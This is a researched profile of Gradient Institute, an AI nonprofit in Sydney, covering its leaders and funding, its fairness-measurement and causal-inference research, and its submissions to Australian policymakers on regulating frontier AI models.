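# The leadership of Gradient Institute: Bill Simpson-Young, Tiberio Caetano and its research staff

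## Who leads Gradient Institute and what they did before

Gradient Institute is an independent nonprofit in Sydney that does research on artificial intelligence (AI), advises governments and companies on using it safely, and runs courses. Bill Simpson-Young has been its chief executive and Tiberio Caetano its chief scientist from the start. Its founders were Insurance Australia Group (IAG), the country's largest general insurer; the University of Sydney; and Data61, the digital arm of the national science agency, CSIRO. Its income comes from grants, donations and contracts, and some of it comes from companies and government departments that its leaders advise.

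### Founding and funding

Some sources date the institute to 2018, when it was announced, and others to 2019, when it was incorporated. The partners announced it on 13 December 2018 in CSIRO's *Gradient Institute to create ethically aware Artificial Intelligence* (2018), which also named Simpson-Young and Caetano as its leaders. Stoago's *What does GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD do for the Australian Government?*, a profile compiled from official registers, gives an incorporation date of 20 February 2019. CivicGraph's *GRADIENT INSTITUTE LTD*, which uses charity-register data, gives a registration date of 19 February. One of these is probably off by a day. The institute counts from 2019 in its *2025 Impact Report*.

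The announcement listed Data61 as a founding partner, but by July 2026 Gradient Institute named only IAG and the University of Sydney as its "foundation members". This doesn't prove that Data61 withdrew, because a founding partner need not have become a member of the company. Data61 and Gradient Institute were still working together in 2025 on ways to measure the hacking ability of AI models.

According to CivicGraph, Gradient Institute had revenue of between A$2.0 million and A$2.5 million a year from 2020 to 2023 and the equivalent of seven to nine full-time staff. IAG has given it grants since its founding. Gradient Institute calls these grants "significant" but doesn't state the amount. Google's philanthropic arm, Google.org, has paid for AI education, and Gradient Institute has also announced a donation from the technology studio Cadent for technical safety research.

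Federal contracts listed in Stoago total about $254,000 for 2020 to 2023, under 3% of the institute's revenue over those years. They grew to $389,000 in 2024 and $710,000 in 2025. If revenue has stayed near its 2023 level, the 2025 contracts would equal about a third of a year's income, though a contract's value can be spread over several years. The biggest federal client is the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, at $902,000 since 2020, followed by the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence and cyber security agency, at $484,000. Two-thirds of the contracts came through limited tender, in which an agency approaches chosen suppliers without an open competition. The largest single contract, for $270,000, pays for research on how groups of AI agents go wrong. An AI agent is a language model with software that lets it plan, act through tools, observe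 the result and repeat.

The Department of Industry is the institute's largest federal customer and has also received formal submissions from it on AI policy. IAG was the lead partner at the founding, gives the institute grants, and takes its advice on IAG's own AI systems. Gradient Institute's *Our Team* lists Julie Batch, who spoke for IAG at the launch as its chief customer officer, as a non-executive board member, and an IAG analytics director as an associate. None of this shows that a funder has changed a finding. The institute bases its claim to independence on having no shareholders and no AI products to sell. That claim is fair, but it doesn't establish independence from the organisations the institute advises.

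### Bill Simpson-Young

Simpson-Young's background is in running research and engineering teams. He has degrees in computer science, history of art and cognitive science, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young*, and he started out as a software engineer and research assistant in machine learning. Machine learning means building software that learns its rules from data instead of having a programmer write them.

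His first work in the field was on C4.5, a program for building decision trees and one of the earliest machine learning tools used commercially. The program learns from past cases with known outcomes. It finds the question that best separates cases with different outcomes, such as whether a loan applicant's income is above a certain sum, and then repeats the search within each group. To classify a new case, it follows the branches that match the case's answers and predicts the most common outcome in the group it reaches. People can read the resulting tree, which is useful because a bank, for example, could trace exactly which answers led it to refuse a loan.

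He then moved into management, leading research and development at the technology companies Canon and Unisys. He also sat on the executive teams of Canon's Australian research laboratory, National ICT Australia (NICTA) and Data61. NICTA, a government-funded research organisation that later became part of Data61, was part of nearly every career described below. For seven years, until 2016, he also taught a master's course on innovation in information technology at the University of Sydney.

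At Data61, a government laboratory, Simpson-Young was director of engineering and design, with a team of 100 data scientists, engineers, designers and product managers. They worked on data privacy, mapping systems, computational law (putting legal rules into a form that software can apply) and what his biography calls "ethically-aware" machine learning. The last of these was the institute's founding theme. He held the post until 2018, as Sydney Business Insights' *Bill Simpson-Young* confirms, then moved to the institute. He has since sat on federal and state advisory bodies on AI.

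### Tiberio Caetano and Ambiata

Caetano studied theoretical physics as an undergraduate, then took a degree in electrical engineering and a doctorate in computer science, and held research positions in Brazil, Canada, France and Australia, according to an earlier version of Gradient Institute's *Tiberio Caetano*. He spent ten of those years at NICTA, where he rose from researcher to manager of a machine learning research group. The current version of *Tiberio Caetano* reports more than 60 papers and more than 20 PhD and honours students, and he is an honorary professor at the Australian National University.

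Caetano's commercial work is the part of his career most relevant to his later arguments. He co-founded Ambiata, a company that grew out of NICTA. As its chief scientist, he led the design of algorithms that decided what price to quote individual customers, how to score them for credit, which advertisements to show them and how to put together their insurance products. According to his biography, these algorithms touched "millions of consumers" in banking, telecommunications, media, insurance and retail.

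APAC CIOOutlook's *Ambiata*, a promotional trade profile from 2017, describes how Ambiata reorganised a client's data into a record for each customer and ran experiments to find out which offers changed people's behaviour. Its models then produced thousands of predictions and decisions about each customer, which went straight into the client's marketing systems. One client, one of Australia's two largest grocery chains, had been emailing every loyalty-card holder the same long list of promotions. Ambiata read in the checkout data daily and generated a separate catalogue for each person, except for a small percentage of customers who served as a control group. By Ambiata's account, the difference in spending between the groups came to millions of dollars in extra sales.

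Two ideas in that example recur throughout Caetano's work. The first is the objective, the quantity that designers set a learning system to maximise or minimise, such as profit or prediction error. According to the profile, the objective here was profit growth. The second is the causal effect, the change in an outcome that an action produces, as distinct from a correlation between the two. Loyal shoppers might open more emails and also spend more, without the emails causing any of the spending, and a control group is the standard way to tell causation from correlation. But a test like this measures the effect on sales, and finding out whether the shoppers ended up better off requires measuring that too. Caetano seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Sydney Business Insights' *Tiberio Caetano* attributes to him the belief that a more ethical world depends on understanding how actions cause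 changes in wellbeing.

Sydney Business Insights says Caetano co-founded Ambiata in 2012, but the institute's earlier biography says 2013. Press coverage from the period suggests that both dates could be right, for different events. iTnews' *Aussie firm touts data science as a service*, undated but probably from 2012, calls Ambiata an "embryonic" subsidiary of NICTA that was already looking for corporate customers. Riley's *Tapping the NICTA talent pool*, probably from 2013, describes it as still wholly owned by NICTA but about to leave, with Rami Mukhtar as chief executive. Most likely, the business started inside NICTA in 2012, and 2013 refers to the separate company or to the preparations for one.

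The date of the sale to IAG is less certain. Caetano's current biography gives 2014, which would be soon after the spin-out, and the other accounts give no year. CSIRO's announcement shows that IAG owned all of Ambiata by December 2018. Caetano thus went from an IAG subsidiary to an institute with IAG as its lead partner, much as Simpson-Young went there from Data61.

### The early technical staff

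Lachlan McCalman, another co-founder, also began in physics. He has an honours degree in theoretical physics from the Australian National University and a doctorate in machine learning from the University of Sydney, according to The Conversation's *Lachlan McCalman*. At NICTA he led large collaborations with natural scientists, including a $6.6 million federal project that combined data to study geothermal energy and a $12 million project on scientific discovery from big data. He then ran the Inference Systems Engineering group at Data61.

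McCalman specialised in prediction from patchy data, where the model's uncertainty matters as well as its predictions. Some applications were geological, but *Lachlan McCalman*, a speaker biography at the International Association of Privacy Professionals, also mentions targeted auditing, in which an agency uses predictions to decide whom to inspect. The same biography traces his group's concern with the ethics of AI to this work. At the institute he was chief practitioner and later chief technology officer, and worked on fairness in algorithms. By May 2026 the institute listed him as "Co-founder and former CTO".

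Finnian Lattimore was a principal researcher by December 2019, when Gradient Institute's *Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019) announced papers she had written with David Rohde of the advertising company Criteo. Her field was causal inference, which uses statistics to estimate causal effects from data, including data that didn't come from an experiment. Her work fit well with Caetano's, since his company had sold this kind of analysis to retailers and banks. Neither she nor McCalman is on the institute's staff list of August 2026.

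Dan Steinberg, another early researcher, worked at NICTA from 2013, at Data61 from 2016, and at the institute as a principal researcher from 2019 to 2023. He has since returned to CSIRO, where he leads a team on decisions and statistical learning, according to CSIRO's *Dan Steinberg*. The institute's first technical staff came largely from one publicly funded research community, and most had worked on the same sort of problem.

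### The current research staff

Gradient Institute's *Safe and Responsible AI for Public Benefit* listed ten people in August 2026. Alistair Reid is head of research engineering and Ali Akbari is director of AI practice. Simon O'Callaghan, head of technical AI governance, has a background similar to the founders'. He has a degree in electrical engineering and a doctorate in computer science, and he spent 15 years applying machine learning to robotics, urban planning and geophysics. At the institute he has overseen the assessment of AI systems that affect millions of people, according to Gradient Institute's *Simon O’Callaghan*, and he has written reports with the Australian Human Rights Commission, CSIRO and the philanthropic Minderoo Foundation.

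Most of these people have a background in applied statistics, estimating something from imperfect data and then acting on the estimate. Several of the systems they worked on were already in use on the public. Caetano's algorithms set prices and scored borrowers, McCalman's group helped choose whom to audit, and O'Callaghan has examined systems of this kind from the outside. They know how to build the kind of algorithm they write about, one that treats some customers worse than others.

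Their experience bears less directly on advanced AI. The International AI Safety Report 2025, an expert review of the field, uses that term for the most capable general-purpose AI systems now and the more capable ones to come. The makers of a model that predicts who will renew a subscription can test it on that one task against a control group, but a general-purpose model has no fixed list of tasks. None of the careers above includes a job at a company that trains the most capable models. The institute's staff have gained experience with these systems in other ways, including three joint testing exercises in 2025 with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government-backed bodies that evaluate AI models.

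Of the researchers, Liam Carroll fits the older pattern least. He joined in August 2024, when Gradient Institute (2024) announced his arrival and that of Alberto Chierici, a specialist in dialogue systems. Carroll is a mathematician with a master's degree from the University of Melbourne. Before joining, he worked independently on a grant, studying how neural networks change in stages as they train. Timaeus, an AI safety research group, jointly funds his position, according to Gradient Institute's *Liam Carroll*.

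He studies singular learning theory, which starts from the fact that many different settings of a neural network's internal numbers can produce the same behaviour. This breaks the textbook statistical assumption that there is one best setting. The theory uses geometry to measure how much the settings can vary around a given solution, and relates that measure to how well the network will handle new data and to sudden shifts in what it learns during training.

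Carroll aims to turn this into tools for checking that AI systems are safe. A model may have abilities that its developers haven't tested for or don't know about. In 2025 the institute worked with Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on methods to detect such abilities before they show up in use.

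## The case for building ethics into an algorithm's design

In its early years, Gradient Institute worked mostly on simpler systems than the ones Carroll studies. Each had one objective and one task, such as predicting who would repay a loan. The institute's researchers argued that such a system optimizes only its objective. Anyone who wants it to behave ethically therefore has to decide what the ethical aims are, turn them into quantities the system can work with, and check the results.

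Before the institute existed, Lachlan McCalman, then at Data61, argued in *Ethics by numbers* (2018) that learning algorithms "work blindly towards the mathematical objective set by their designers", so designers must make ethical behaviour part of the task. The fullest version of this argument is in Gradient Institute's *Practical Challenges for Ethical AI* (2019), a white paper published under the institute's name alone. Its main example is a bank that uses a model to predict repayment and approves whichever loans bring the most profit. If refusing everyone from a racial minority raised profit, the system would refuse them, because nothing in its objective counts against doing so.

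The by-lines on the institute's early essays vary. Gradient Institute credits Simon O'Callaghan and Alistair Reid with "Ignorance isn't bliss", on how systems that learn from historical data carry old biases forward. Its website gives "Helping machines to help us" the same summary, possibly by mistake. Data61 reprinted that essay in *A powerful genie* (2019), with only the institute as author. *Whose ethics?* names McCalman as the author of a third essay, on who decides a system's ethical stance. Caetano and Simpson-Young are also named on formal advice, including *Gradient Institute's submission to the public consultation* (2019) on Australia's AI ethics framework.

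### From aims to numbers

Translating an aim into numbers can go wrong even when designers mean well. The white paper describes a team that doesn't want its résumé-screening system to discriminate against women, so it deletes the gender column. The system can still infer gender from correlated details. Deleting the column can even make things worse, because the system can no longer distinguish a woman who left work for several years to raise children from a man who couldn't find a job for that long, and nobody can check for the problem without the column.

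A second risk is the proxy, a measurable stand-in for something designers can't measure. One American health system wanted to send its sickest patients to a special care programme, and used each patient's predicted treatment cost as a proxy for how sick they were. Black patients had poorer access to care, so less was spent on treating them. At the same predicted cost, they were sicker than white patients, and the system passed them over more often.

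In 2020, Caetano turned these lessons into advice for organisations in *Three habits to cultivate when converting ethical AI principles into ethical AI*, a post on the OECD's blog. The habits are to put the principles with the most impact first, to make guidance no more specific than it needs to be, and to ask questions instead of handing out to-do lists. For example, he suggests asking what the worst thing is that a system could do while still meeting its designers' goal. This is a good test of an objective because it makes people look for what the objective leaves out.

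### Measuring unfairness in prices and scores

The institute published its most technical work on this in early 2020, in two papers on regression, which means predicting a number, such as an insurance premium. Most earlier fairness research dealt with yes-or-no decisions, where a researcher can count how often each group gets a loan. A premium has too many possible values to count this way, and comparing averages can miss real differences. For example, a model might be right on average for two groups but make much larger errors for one of them.

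Both papers use three standard criteria. In these, S is the model's score, Y is the true outcome and A is the protected attribute. A protected attribute is a personal characteristic, such as sex or race, on which the law or ethics restricts unequal treatment. For example, an insurer might predict what each customer's claims will cost, with sex as the protected attribute.

- Independence (S ⊥ A) holds if the predictions have the same distribution for men and women.
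- Separation (S ⊥ A | Y) holds if, among customers whose claims turn out to cost the same, the predictions have the same distribution for men and women.
- Sufficiency (Y ⊥ A | S) holds if, among customers with the same prediction, the actual costs have the same distribution for men and women.

In *Fairness Measures for Regression via Probabilistic Classification*, Steinberg, Reid and O'Callaghan (2020) avoided the counting problem by training a second model, a classifier, to predict a person's group from their score, instead of comparing scores between groups. If the classifier does no better than a guess based only on the size of each group, the scores carry no information about the group and independence holds. For separation, they compared a classifier that uses both the score and the true outcome with one that uses only the outcome, so any improvement must come from the score. For sufficiency,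 they compared the classifier that uses both with one that uses only the score.

They turned the comparison into a number in two ways. One is a ratio of probabilities, which equals 1 when the model is fair. The other is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. For independence the estimate is

I(S; A) ≈ (1/n) Σ log [ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ) / P(aᵢ)]

where n is the number of people, ρ(aᵢ | sᵢ) is the probability the classifier gives to person i's actual group, and P(aᵢ) is that group's share of the population. Dividing by the largest value it could take puts the result on a scale from 0, perfectly fair, to 1, where the score gives the group away completely. For example, with two groups of equal size, a classifier that is always 80% confident and is right 80% of the time gives a value of about 0.28.

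They first tried the measures on 1,000 simulated people, 70% of them in one group. The mutual information results were:

| Simulated case | Independence | Separation | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No difference between groups | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| One group's scores shifted | 0.27 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| One group's true outcomes shifted | about 0 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Scores more spread out for one group | 0.08 | 0.32 | 0.26 |

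In the third case, an auditor who checked only independence would pass a model that fails the other two criteria badly. In the last case, the measures detect a difference in spread that comparing averages would miss.

The researchers then used real data on violent crime in 1,994 American communities, with majority-Black communities as the protected group. A model built for accuracy predicted too much crime in Black communities, even compared with other communities with the same recorded crime rate. It did not meet separation but nearly met sufficiency. When the researchers pushed the model towards separation, using a penalty from earlier work by Richard Berk and colleagues, its errors grew and it stopped meeting sufficiency.

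Some of these conflicts are unavoidable. Independence requires two groups to have the same distribution of scores, and sufficiency requires a given score to correspond to the same outcome rate in both groups. Both criteria can hold only if the groups have the same overall outcome rate. If their real rates differ, no model can meet both, however much data its designers have.

### Turning the measure into a penalty

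The second paper, Steinberg, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Fast Fair Regression via Efficient Approximations of Mutual Information*, put the measure into the training itself. Its six authors included Caetano, McCalman and Finnian Lattimore. A learning algorithm normally adjusts a model to make its prediction error as small as possible, usually with a small penalty for complexity. They added a third term:

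total loss = prediction error + λ × complexity + γ × unfairness

The designer sets γ, the weight of the penalty for unfairness. At zero there is no penalty, and as γ rises the algorithm gives up more accuracy to make the protected attribute harder to guess from the scores. This expresses the institute's general argument mathematically, by including the ethical aim in the objective and having a person choose how much weight it gets.

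Speed was the difficulty, because the classifier has to be retrained every time the main model changes, which can mean hundreds of times in one run. The researchers therefore used a simpler classifier that can be solved in one step. Its running time grew in proportion to the amount of data, while the time for Berk's penalties grew with the square of that amount. With ten times as much data, their method would take about ten times as long and Berk's about a hundred times as long.

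They compared the methods on the crime data and on data from 5,000 law students, predicting the students' grades with race as the protected attribute. A version of their classifier that could represent curved relationships did best on the crime data, and one of Berk's penalties came close at some settings. A version limited to straight-line relationships mostly worked on the law students but did badly on the crime data. It couldn't find all the information about race in the crime scores, so the penalty missed some of the unfairness. The team left sufficiency out of the comparison because the ordinary models already met it, so the experiments don't show how well the method enforces that criterion.

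In the OECD article, about three months later, Caetano himself warned that organisations sometimes focus too much on balancing accuracy against fairness inside the algorithm. This can mean making predictions worse for privileged groups to close the gap. He preferred to make them better for disadvantaged groups, by collecting better data about those groups and understanding their circumstances. The two positions are compatible, but his own group's method is limited because a penalty can even out errors without making anyone's predictions more accurate.

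### Later tests of the method

Other researchers tested this work in 2021, when *Achieving Fairness with a Simple Ridge Penalty* compared it with a rival method. The paper notes that Steinberg's team hadn't published code for their linear model, so the comparison required reimplementing it.

In 2025, Almajed, Tabar and Najafirad reported a more serious problem. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of the Sensitivity of Density-Ratio Estimation Based Fairness Measurement*, they tested how much the ratio version of the measure depends on the choice of classifier. They trained 22 models on each of three datasets, covering law students' grades, crime and medical insurance costs. They ranked the models by fairness, then swapped in another classifier and ranked them again. A reliable measure should give much the same order each time.

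Three closely related classifiers ranked the models similarly, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 1, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship. More flexible classifiers often produced different rankings. For independence, the rankings from standard logistic regression and one flexible version had correlations of 0.15, −0.35 and 0.13 on the three datasets. A negative correlation means that models that looked fairer by one method tended to look less fair by the other. Methods that estimate the ratio without a classifier also produced differing rankings.

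Almajed and colleagues then built 40 artificial datasets and found that the disagreement grew as the groups became more different. One likely reason is that the ratio divides the classifier's probability that someone is in one group by its probability that they are in the other. If the first probability is 99.9%, the ratio is 999, and at 99.99% it is 9,999. A few people can therefore dominate the average, and a tiny change in the classifier's probabilities can change the result.

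Steinberg and colleagues warned about this in 2020 and found the mutual information version more stable. The 2025 results therefore count more against the ratio than against the measure the institute used in training. But mutual information also depends on a classifier, and the institute's failure with straight-line relationships on the crime data shows that the choice of classifier matters there too. This is a problem for auditing, one of the uses the 2020 researchers had in mind, because a company could try several classifiers and report whichever one made its model look best.

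### From criteria to harms

The institute's later work for banks started by considering the people affected. It worked with the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator, to develop a way to assess fairness in credit scoring and customer marketing. McCalman and colleagues from the software company ServiceNow, Canada's Vector Institute and the University of Tübingen then explained the ideas behind this approach in "Assessing AI Fairness in Finance", a 2022 article in the magazine *Computer*.

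The method begins with a list of the harms and benefits a system could bring and the people who would experience them. The assessor can then pick measures that match the list. In lending, for example, one harm is refusing someone who would have repaid, and another is lending to someone who can't afford the debt. A bank that counted only approvals would treat the second as a benefit. Starting with the list is more useful than starting with a mathematical criterion, because people outside the technical team can debate it. But the list doesn't determine how many unaffordable loans are as bad as one unfair refusal.

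Institute staff made similar arguments to the public and to government. In 2020 Caetano and the legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall wrote Gradient Institute's *Submission to Australian Human Rights Commission*, about the commission's paper on human rights and technology. The institute also wrote a technical paper on algorithmic bias with the commission, Data61 and the consumer organisations CHOICE and the Consumer Policy Research Centre. Caetano and Simpson-Young presented the technical paper to a general audience in a January 2021 article about preventing AI from deepening social inequality.

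### Predicting what an action will do

Fairness measures describe a model's predictions, but an ethical decision also depends on what happens when people act on them. The white paper describes a model that predicted which pneumonia patients were likely to die. It rated patients with asthma as low risk, which matched the hospital's records. These patients rarely died because doctors knew they were in danger and often sent them straight to intensive care. Using the model to decide whom to admit would have taken away the care that kept them alive.

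Lattimore researched this kind of mistake. In an invented example, a school with 1,000 students, half of them struggling, runs a support programme.

| Group | Students | Enrolled | Pass rate if enrolled | Pass rate if not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Struggling | 500 | 400 | 50% | 40% |
| Not struggling | 500 | 100 | 90% | 80% |

The programme raises the pass rate by 10 points, both for students who were already likely to fail and for the rest. It looks harmful in the raw figures because it mostly enrols students from the first group. Of the 500 students who enrolled, 290 pass (58%), compared with 360 (72%) of the 500 who didn't.

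The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation for the difference. P(pass | enrolled) is the pass rate among students who happened to enrol, which is 58%. P(pass | do(enrol)) is the pass rate if the school enrolled everyone, which is 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%. If it enrolled nobody, the rate would be 60%. Pearl derives the second kind of quantity from the first using a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. His do-calculus consists of three rules for using the diagram to rewrite a question about an action as one that researchers can answer with existing data. Pearl has long argued that probability theory can't do this without such additions.

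Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, reached the same answers with ordinary probability. They draw the diagram twice, once for the world before the action and once for the world after it. In the school example, the first world has numbers for the share of students who struggle, the chance of enrolling in each group, and the four pass rates. The action changes only who enrols, so the second world shares all the other numbers. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence, gives a probability for each possible set of numbers θ given the data. The prediction averages over them:

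P(y\* | data, t\*) = ∫ P(y\* | θ, t\*) P(θ | data) dθ

Here t\* is the action and y\* is the outcome after it. With 1,000 students, the answers are close to 70% and 60%. With only 20 students, the method would also show how uncertain the answers were.

Their own example has 850 patients and two treatments, with raw success rates of 56% for the first and 54% for the second. If a third factor influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome, as struggling does in the school, the do-calculus puts the rates at 44% and 64%, and the Bayesian method puts them at 44% and 63%. But if the treatment causes the third factor, both methods favour the first treatment. The data are the same in both cases, and only the assumption about what causes what differs. Likewise, if the school's teachers decide who is "struggling" after the programme begins, the programme may have affected the label, and the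 simple correction above could be wrong.

Both approaches therefore need causal assumptions that come from outside the data. Pearl argues this point well. In a passage quoted by the statistician Andrew Gelman in *More on Pearl's and Rubin's frameworks for causal inference*, he says that nothing in Bayesian reasoning compels an analyst to study each subgroup separately and average the results. Pearl wasn't replying to Lattimore and Rohde, but his remark applies to them. The school's reason for separating struggling students from the rest comes from the causal diagram Lattimore and Rohde start with, not from Bayes' rule. Gelman, who disagrees with Pearl on much else, accepts in *“The Book of Why” by Pearl and Mackenzie* (2019) that Pearl's approach may be the best one for many people.

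Lattimore and Rohde's work mainly connects two groups of researchers. In a shorter paper that Gradient Institute announced with the first, they describe the advantage as "mostly conceptual" and acknowledge that their method is more cumbersome and needs more computing. The do-calculus also includes a procedure for determining whether any amount of data could answer a question without further assumptions. If it couldn't, perhaps because nobody recorded an important cause, the Bayesian method can still give an estimate. But part of that estimate will depend on the analyst's prior beliefs however much data there is, and in the worst case the data add nothing. An analyst would need to state those beliefs openly when using the estimate for a decision about people's lives.

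### Who chooses the aims, and for which system

The institute accepted from the start that mathematics can show the trade-offs in a choice, but people still have to make it. The white paper asks whether child protection authorities should remove fewer children from an Indigenous community, to match the rate in a similar non-Indigenous one, if there is evidence of more serious abuse, which no fairness criterion can answer. In 2020, Caetano and three of the institute's fellows argued that an insurer may have good reason not to use a piece of information about a customer even when using it is lawful and improves the prediction. In 2022 the institute released software, developed with the Minderoo Foundation, that lets managers without machine learning expertise set limits on a system's objectives and balance them against each other.

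This moves the choice from engineers to managers, which is an improvement because managers are responsible for what the organisation does, but it doesn't give a say to the customers who live with the result. The white paper recommends including people with diverse views and experiences but offers no method for settling disagreements between them. It does set a limit on using AI, which may be the wrong tool if designers can't express a reasonable ethical aim for the system.

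This position is harder to apply to general-purpose models. The 2020 penalty needs a numerical score, a true outcome to compare it with, and a record of each person's protected attribute. A bank's credit model has the first two, and the bank can often obtain the third. A language model that drafts letters, tutors children and writes software has no single score or outcome. A bank that uses such a model to assess loans can still measure the results of that use, but correcting them does not improve the model's other uses.

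The white paper's claim that designers must write common sense and decency explicitly into computer language is also dated. One of its examples is an automated call centre that refuses a pensioner extra time to pay a bill after a partner's sudden death, because the rules don't allow it. A current language model can recognise a bereavement as a reason for an exception without anyone having programmed that case. It learned to do this from text, and a developer can shape its behaviour further with instructions in plain English. Whether it makes the exception still depends on how its developer trained it and what the company has told it to do.

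## The case that advanced AI needs more than ordinary regulation

A model with no fixed task is also hard to regulate, because most rules depend on knowing what a product is for. Since 2023 Gradient Institute has argued that existing law can handle many AI systems but that the most capable general-purpose models need further measures. It has been less consistent about what those measures should be.

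### A separate track for frontier models

Gradient Institute's early position was close to the view it later opposed. In its *Policy submission on the regulation of AI and automated decision making*, probably from 2022, the institute told the Prime Minister's department that regulation should generally target the terms on which systems built with AI interact with the outside world, rather than AI itself. On this view, a bank would be responsible for unfairly refusing a customer whether a neural network or a clerk made the decision.

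When the Department of Industry published a discussion paper on safe and responsible AI in 2023, the institute kept this view for particular uses of AI. It wanted regulators to apply existing law, explain how it applies, and update it where AI creates new risks. It also criticised the paper's "risk-based" approach for not matching controls to each application's risks. For example, a credit model and a medical chatbot might both count as high-risk, but the credit model needs checks for unfair refusals and the chatbot needs checks for bad advice.

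Gradient Institute now made an exception for frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest capability yet reached. It said the government's approach ignored the new risks these models posed to public safety. It recommended that Australia invest in standards and ways to check compliance, push for international agreements to apply them, and implement them at home. It also wanted a government body with technical expertise that would help existing regulators, advise ministers, and "create and potentially enforce" rules for developing frontier models. The argument for regulating development is that a model could help with hacking before any Australian business uses it.

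### Watching computing power

According to Gradient Institute's *Regulators urged to monitor the AI power struggle closely for potential risks*, Caetano wrote in the *Australian Financial Review* that regulators should pay attention to anyone using vast amounts of computing power for machine learning, to stop "bad actors" from creating harmful systems. He argued that models gain qualitatively new abilities as they grow and use more computing power, while most proposals for regulation dealt only with algorithms and data. Computing power is also easier to see than algorithms or data. Anyone can copy an algorithm, but training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, a building to put them in and a lot of electricity.

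Some governments now use computing power to decide which AI models to regulate. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations. A 2023 US executive order used the same figure for federal reporting, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

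A fixed threshold gets less accurate with time because developers learn to get the same abilities from less computing. If the amount needed halved every year, abilities that take 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years, and soon afterwards a developer could produce them without reaching California's threshold. A threshold is therefore better for deciding which models to examine than for deciding which are dangerous.

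### Advising the government in 2024

In February 2024 Simpson-Young joined the federal government's temporary AI Expert Group, which advised the Department of Industry on testing, transparency and accountability, and on guardrails for high-risk uses of AI. Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young appointed to AI Expert Group* (2024) lists the other 11 members, including Kimberlee Weatherall and the computer scientist Toby Walsh. In May he appeared for 45 minutes before a Senate committee on the adoption of AI, according to Gradient Institute's *Bill Simpson-Young presents to Senate committee*.

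That September the Australian Government (2024) consulted on mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings. The Senate committee's *Final report* (Parliament of Australia, 2024) went further, recommending a dedicated law on high-risk uses across the whole economy that would explicitly list general-purpose models. This differed considerably from the institute's 2023 advice, which left particular uses to existing law.

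### The 2025 submission

The Productivity Commission, the government's independent adviser on economic reform, wanted to put the guardrails on hold. Its interim report of August 2025 made three draft recommendations on AI:

- Governments should finish their gap analyses, which are reviews of whether existing law already covers a new risk. These would look at the extra harm AI could do in each specific use.
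- AI-specific regulation should be a last resort, for uses where governments can't adapt existing rules and technology-neutral regulation isn't feasible. Technology-neutral regulation governs conduct or harm, whatever technology people use.
- The government should pause the mandatory guardrails until the gap analyses are complete.

Gradient Institute replied with *Advanced AI Demands More than the Standard Regulatory Playbook* (2025), a submission with no named author. The argument is therefore the institute's, and Simpson-Young and Caetano may not agree with every detail.

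Gradient Institute begins its case by replacing "AI" in the Commission's recommendations with a hypothetical new technology, such as a new form of transport. This technology has fixed capabilities, scientists understand it well, and people can control its effects through how they use it. The guiding principles would stay the same, so the institute concludes that the Commission is treating all AI as a conventional technology.

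The institute accepts that this is reasonable for some AI, such as the credit scoring and marketing models that companies have used for decades. It gives three reasons why advanced AI is different, drawing on the International AI Safety Report 2025, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led.

The first reason is that advanced AI's capabilities change unpredictably. The international report said future progress could be anything from slow to "extremely rapid", and progress since then has been much closer to the rapid end. Unpredictability is a separate problem from speed, since a regulator could plan for fast, steady progress. The institute also distinguishes changes in capabilities from how quickly people adopt the technology. A gap analysis describes what models could do at the time of the review, and the models may have changed by the time a government acts on it.

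The second reason is that people use general-purpose systems for many tasks that nobody anticipated. A use-by-use review can't cover uses that appear after it ends.

The third reason is that even developers "understand little about how their models operate internally", in the international report's words. The institute doubts that an outside regulator could reliably assess risks that a model's own makers can't explain. Taken alone, this is the weakest of the three reasons, because regulators already approve medicines that work for reasons scientists don't fully understand, based on trials that show what they do. It matters most in combination with the second reason, because a trial tests a drug for a stated condition at a stated dose, and a general-purpose model has no comparable list of uses to test.

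The substitution test is less convincing than these premises, because general principles are supposed to apply to different subjects. "Proportionate" regulation might mean lights and brakes for bicycles, and licences and inspectors for nuclear reactors. The Commission had also left room for AI-specific law where other rules fail, so the institute could have argued that they fail for advanced AI. The institute's objection to the pause is stronger. Stopping work on the guardrails until the reviews finish is safe only if nothing too serious happens in the meantime, and the Commission hadn't shown that.

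Given this diagnosis, the institute proposes a surprisingly mild remedy: a national body to research, monitor and measure AI's capabilities and risks. This work would inform industrial policy as well as regulation and help the government step in quickly where necessary. The institute says the most urgent step is "not necessarily to impose broad, mandatory regulations today". It had an interest in the proposal because it does similar research under government contracts, which is a reason to examine its argument closely but doesn't make it wrong.

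This looks like a softening from 2023. In that year's submission, the institute asked for standards for frontier models, international agreements to apply them and perhaps a body to enforce them. Its 2025 submission repeats none of these requests and mentions regulatory reform only "where appropriate". The two can be reconciled, because standards for a handful of developers aren't "broad" regulation, which the institute never asked for in 2023. It was also answering different questions, about how to regulate AI in 2023 and how to raise productivity in 2025. Still, someone who read only the 2025 submission wouldn't know that the institute had wanted binding rules on frontier development. Its advice on the frontier legislation that the government now plans would show whether it still wants them.

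### The Productivity Commission's case

The Commission's main concern was that poorly designed rules could stifle the development and adoption of AI. Its final report, *Harnessing data and digital technology*, says AI is likely to raise labour productivity by about 4.3% over the next decade, though with considerable uncertainty. The Commission continued to favour relying on existing law first, with technology-specific rules as a last resort.

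There is a good case for this order. A lender that discriminates does the same harm with a spreadsheet as with a neural network, and a separate AI law would lead to arguments about which it had used. Existing regulators also know their fields. Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology, later defended the government's similar approach on this ground, promising "faster rules, applied by regulators who already understand their sectors" in his July 2026 speech *AI Safety Forum*. Australia also has limited influence over AI companies, so a strict local law might burden Australian users without changing what foreign developers do.

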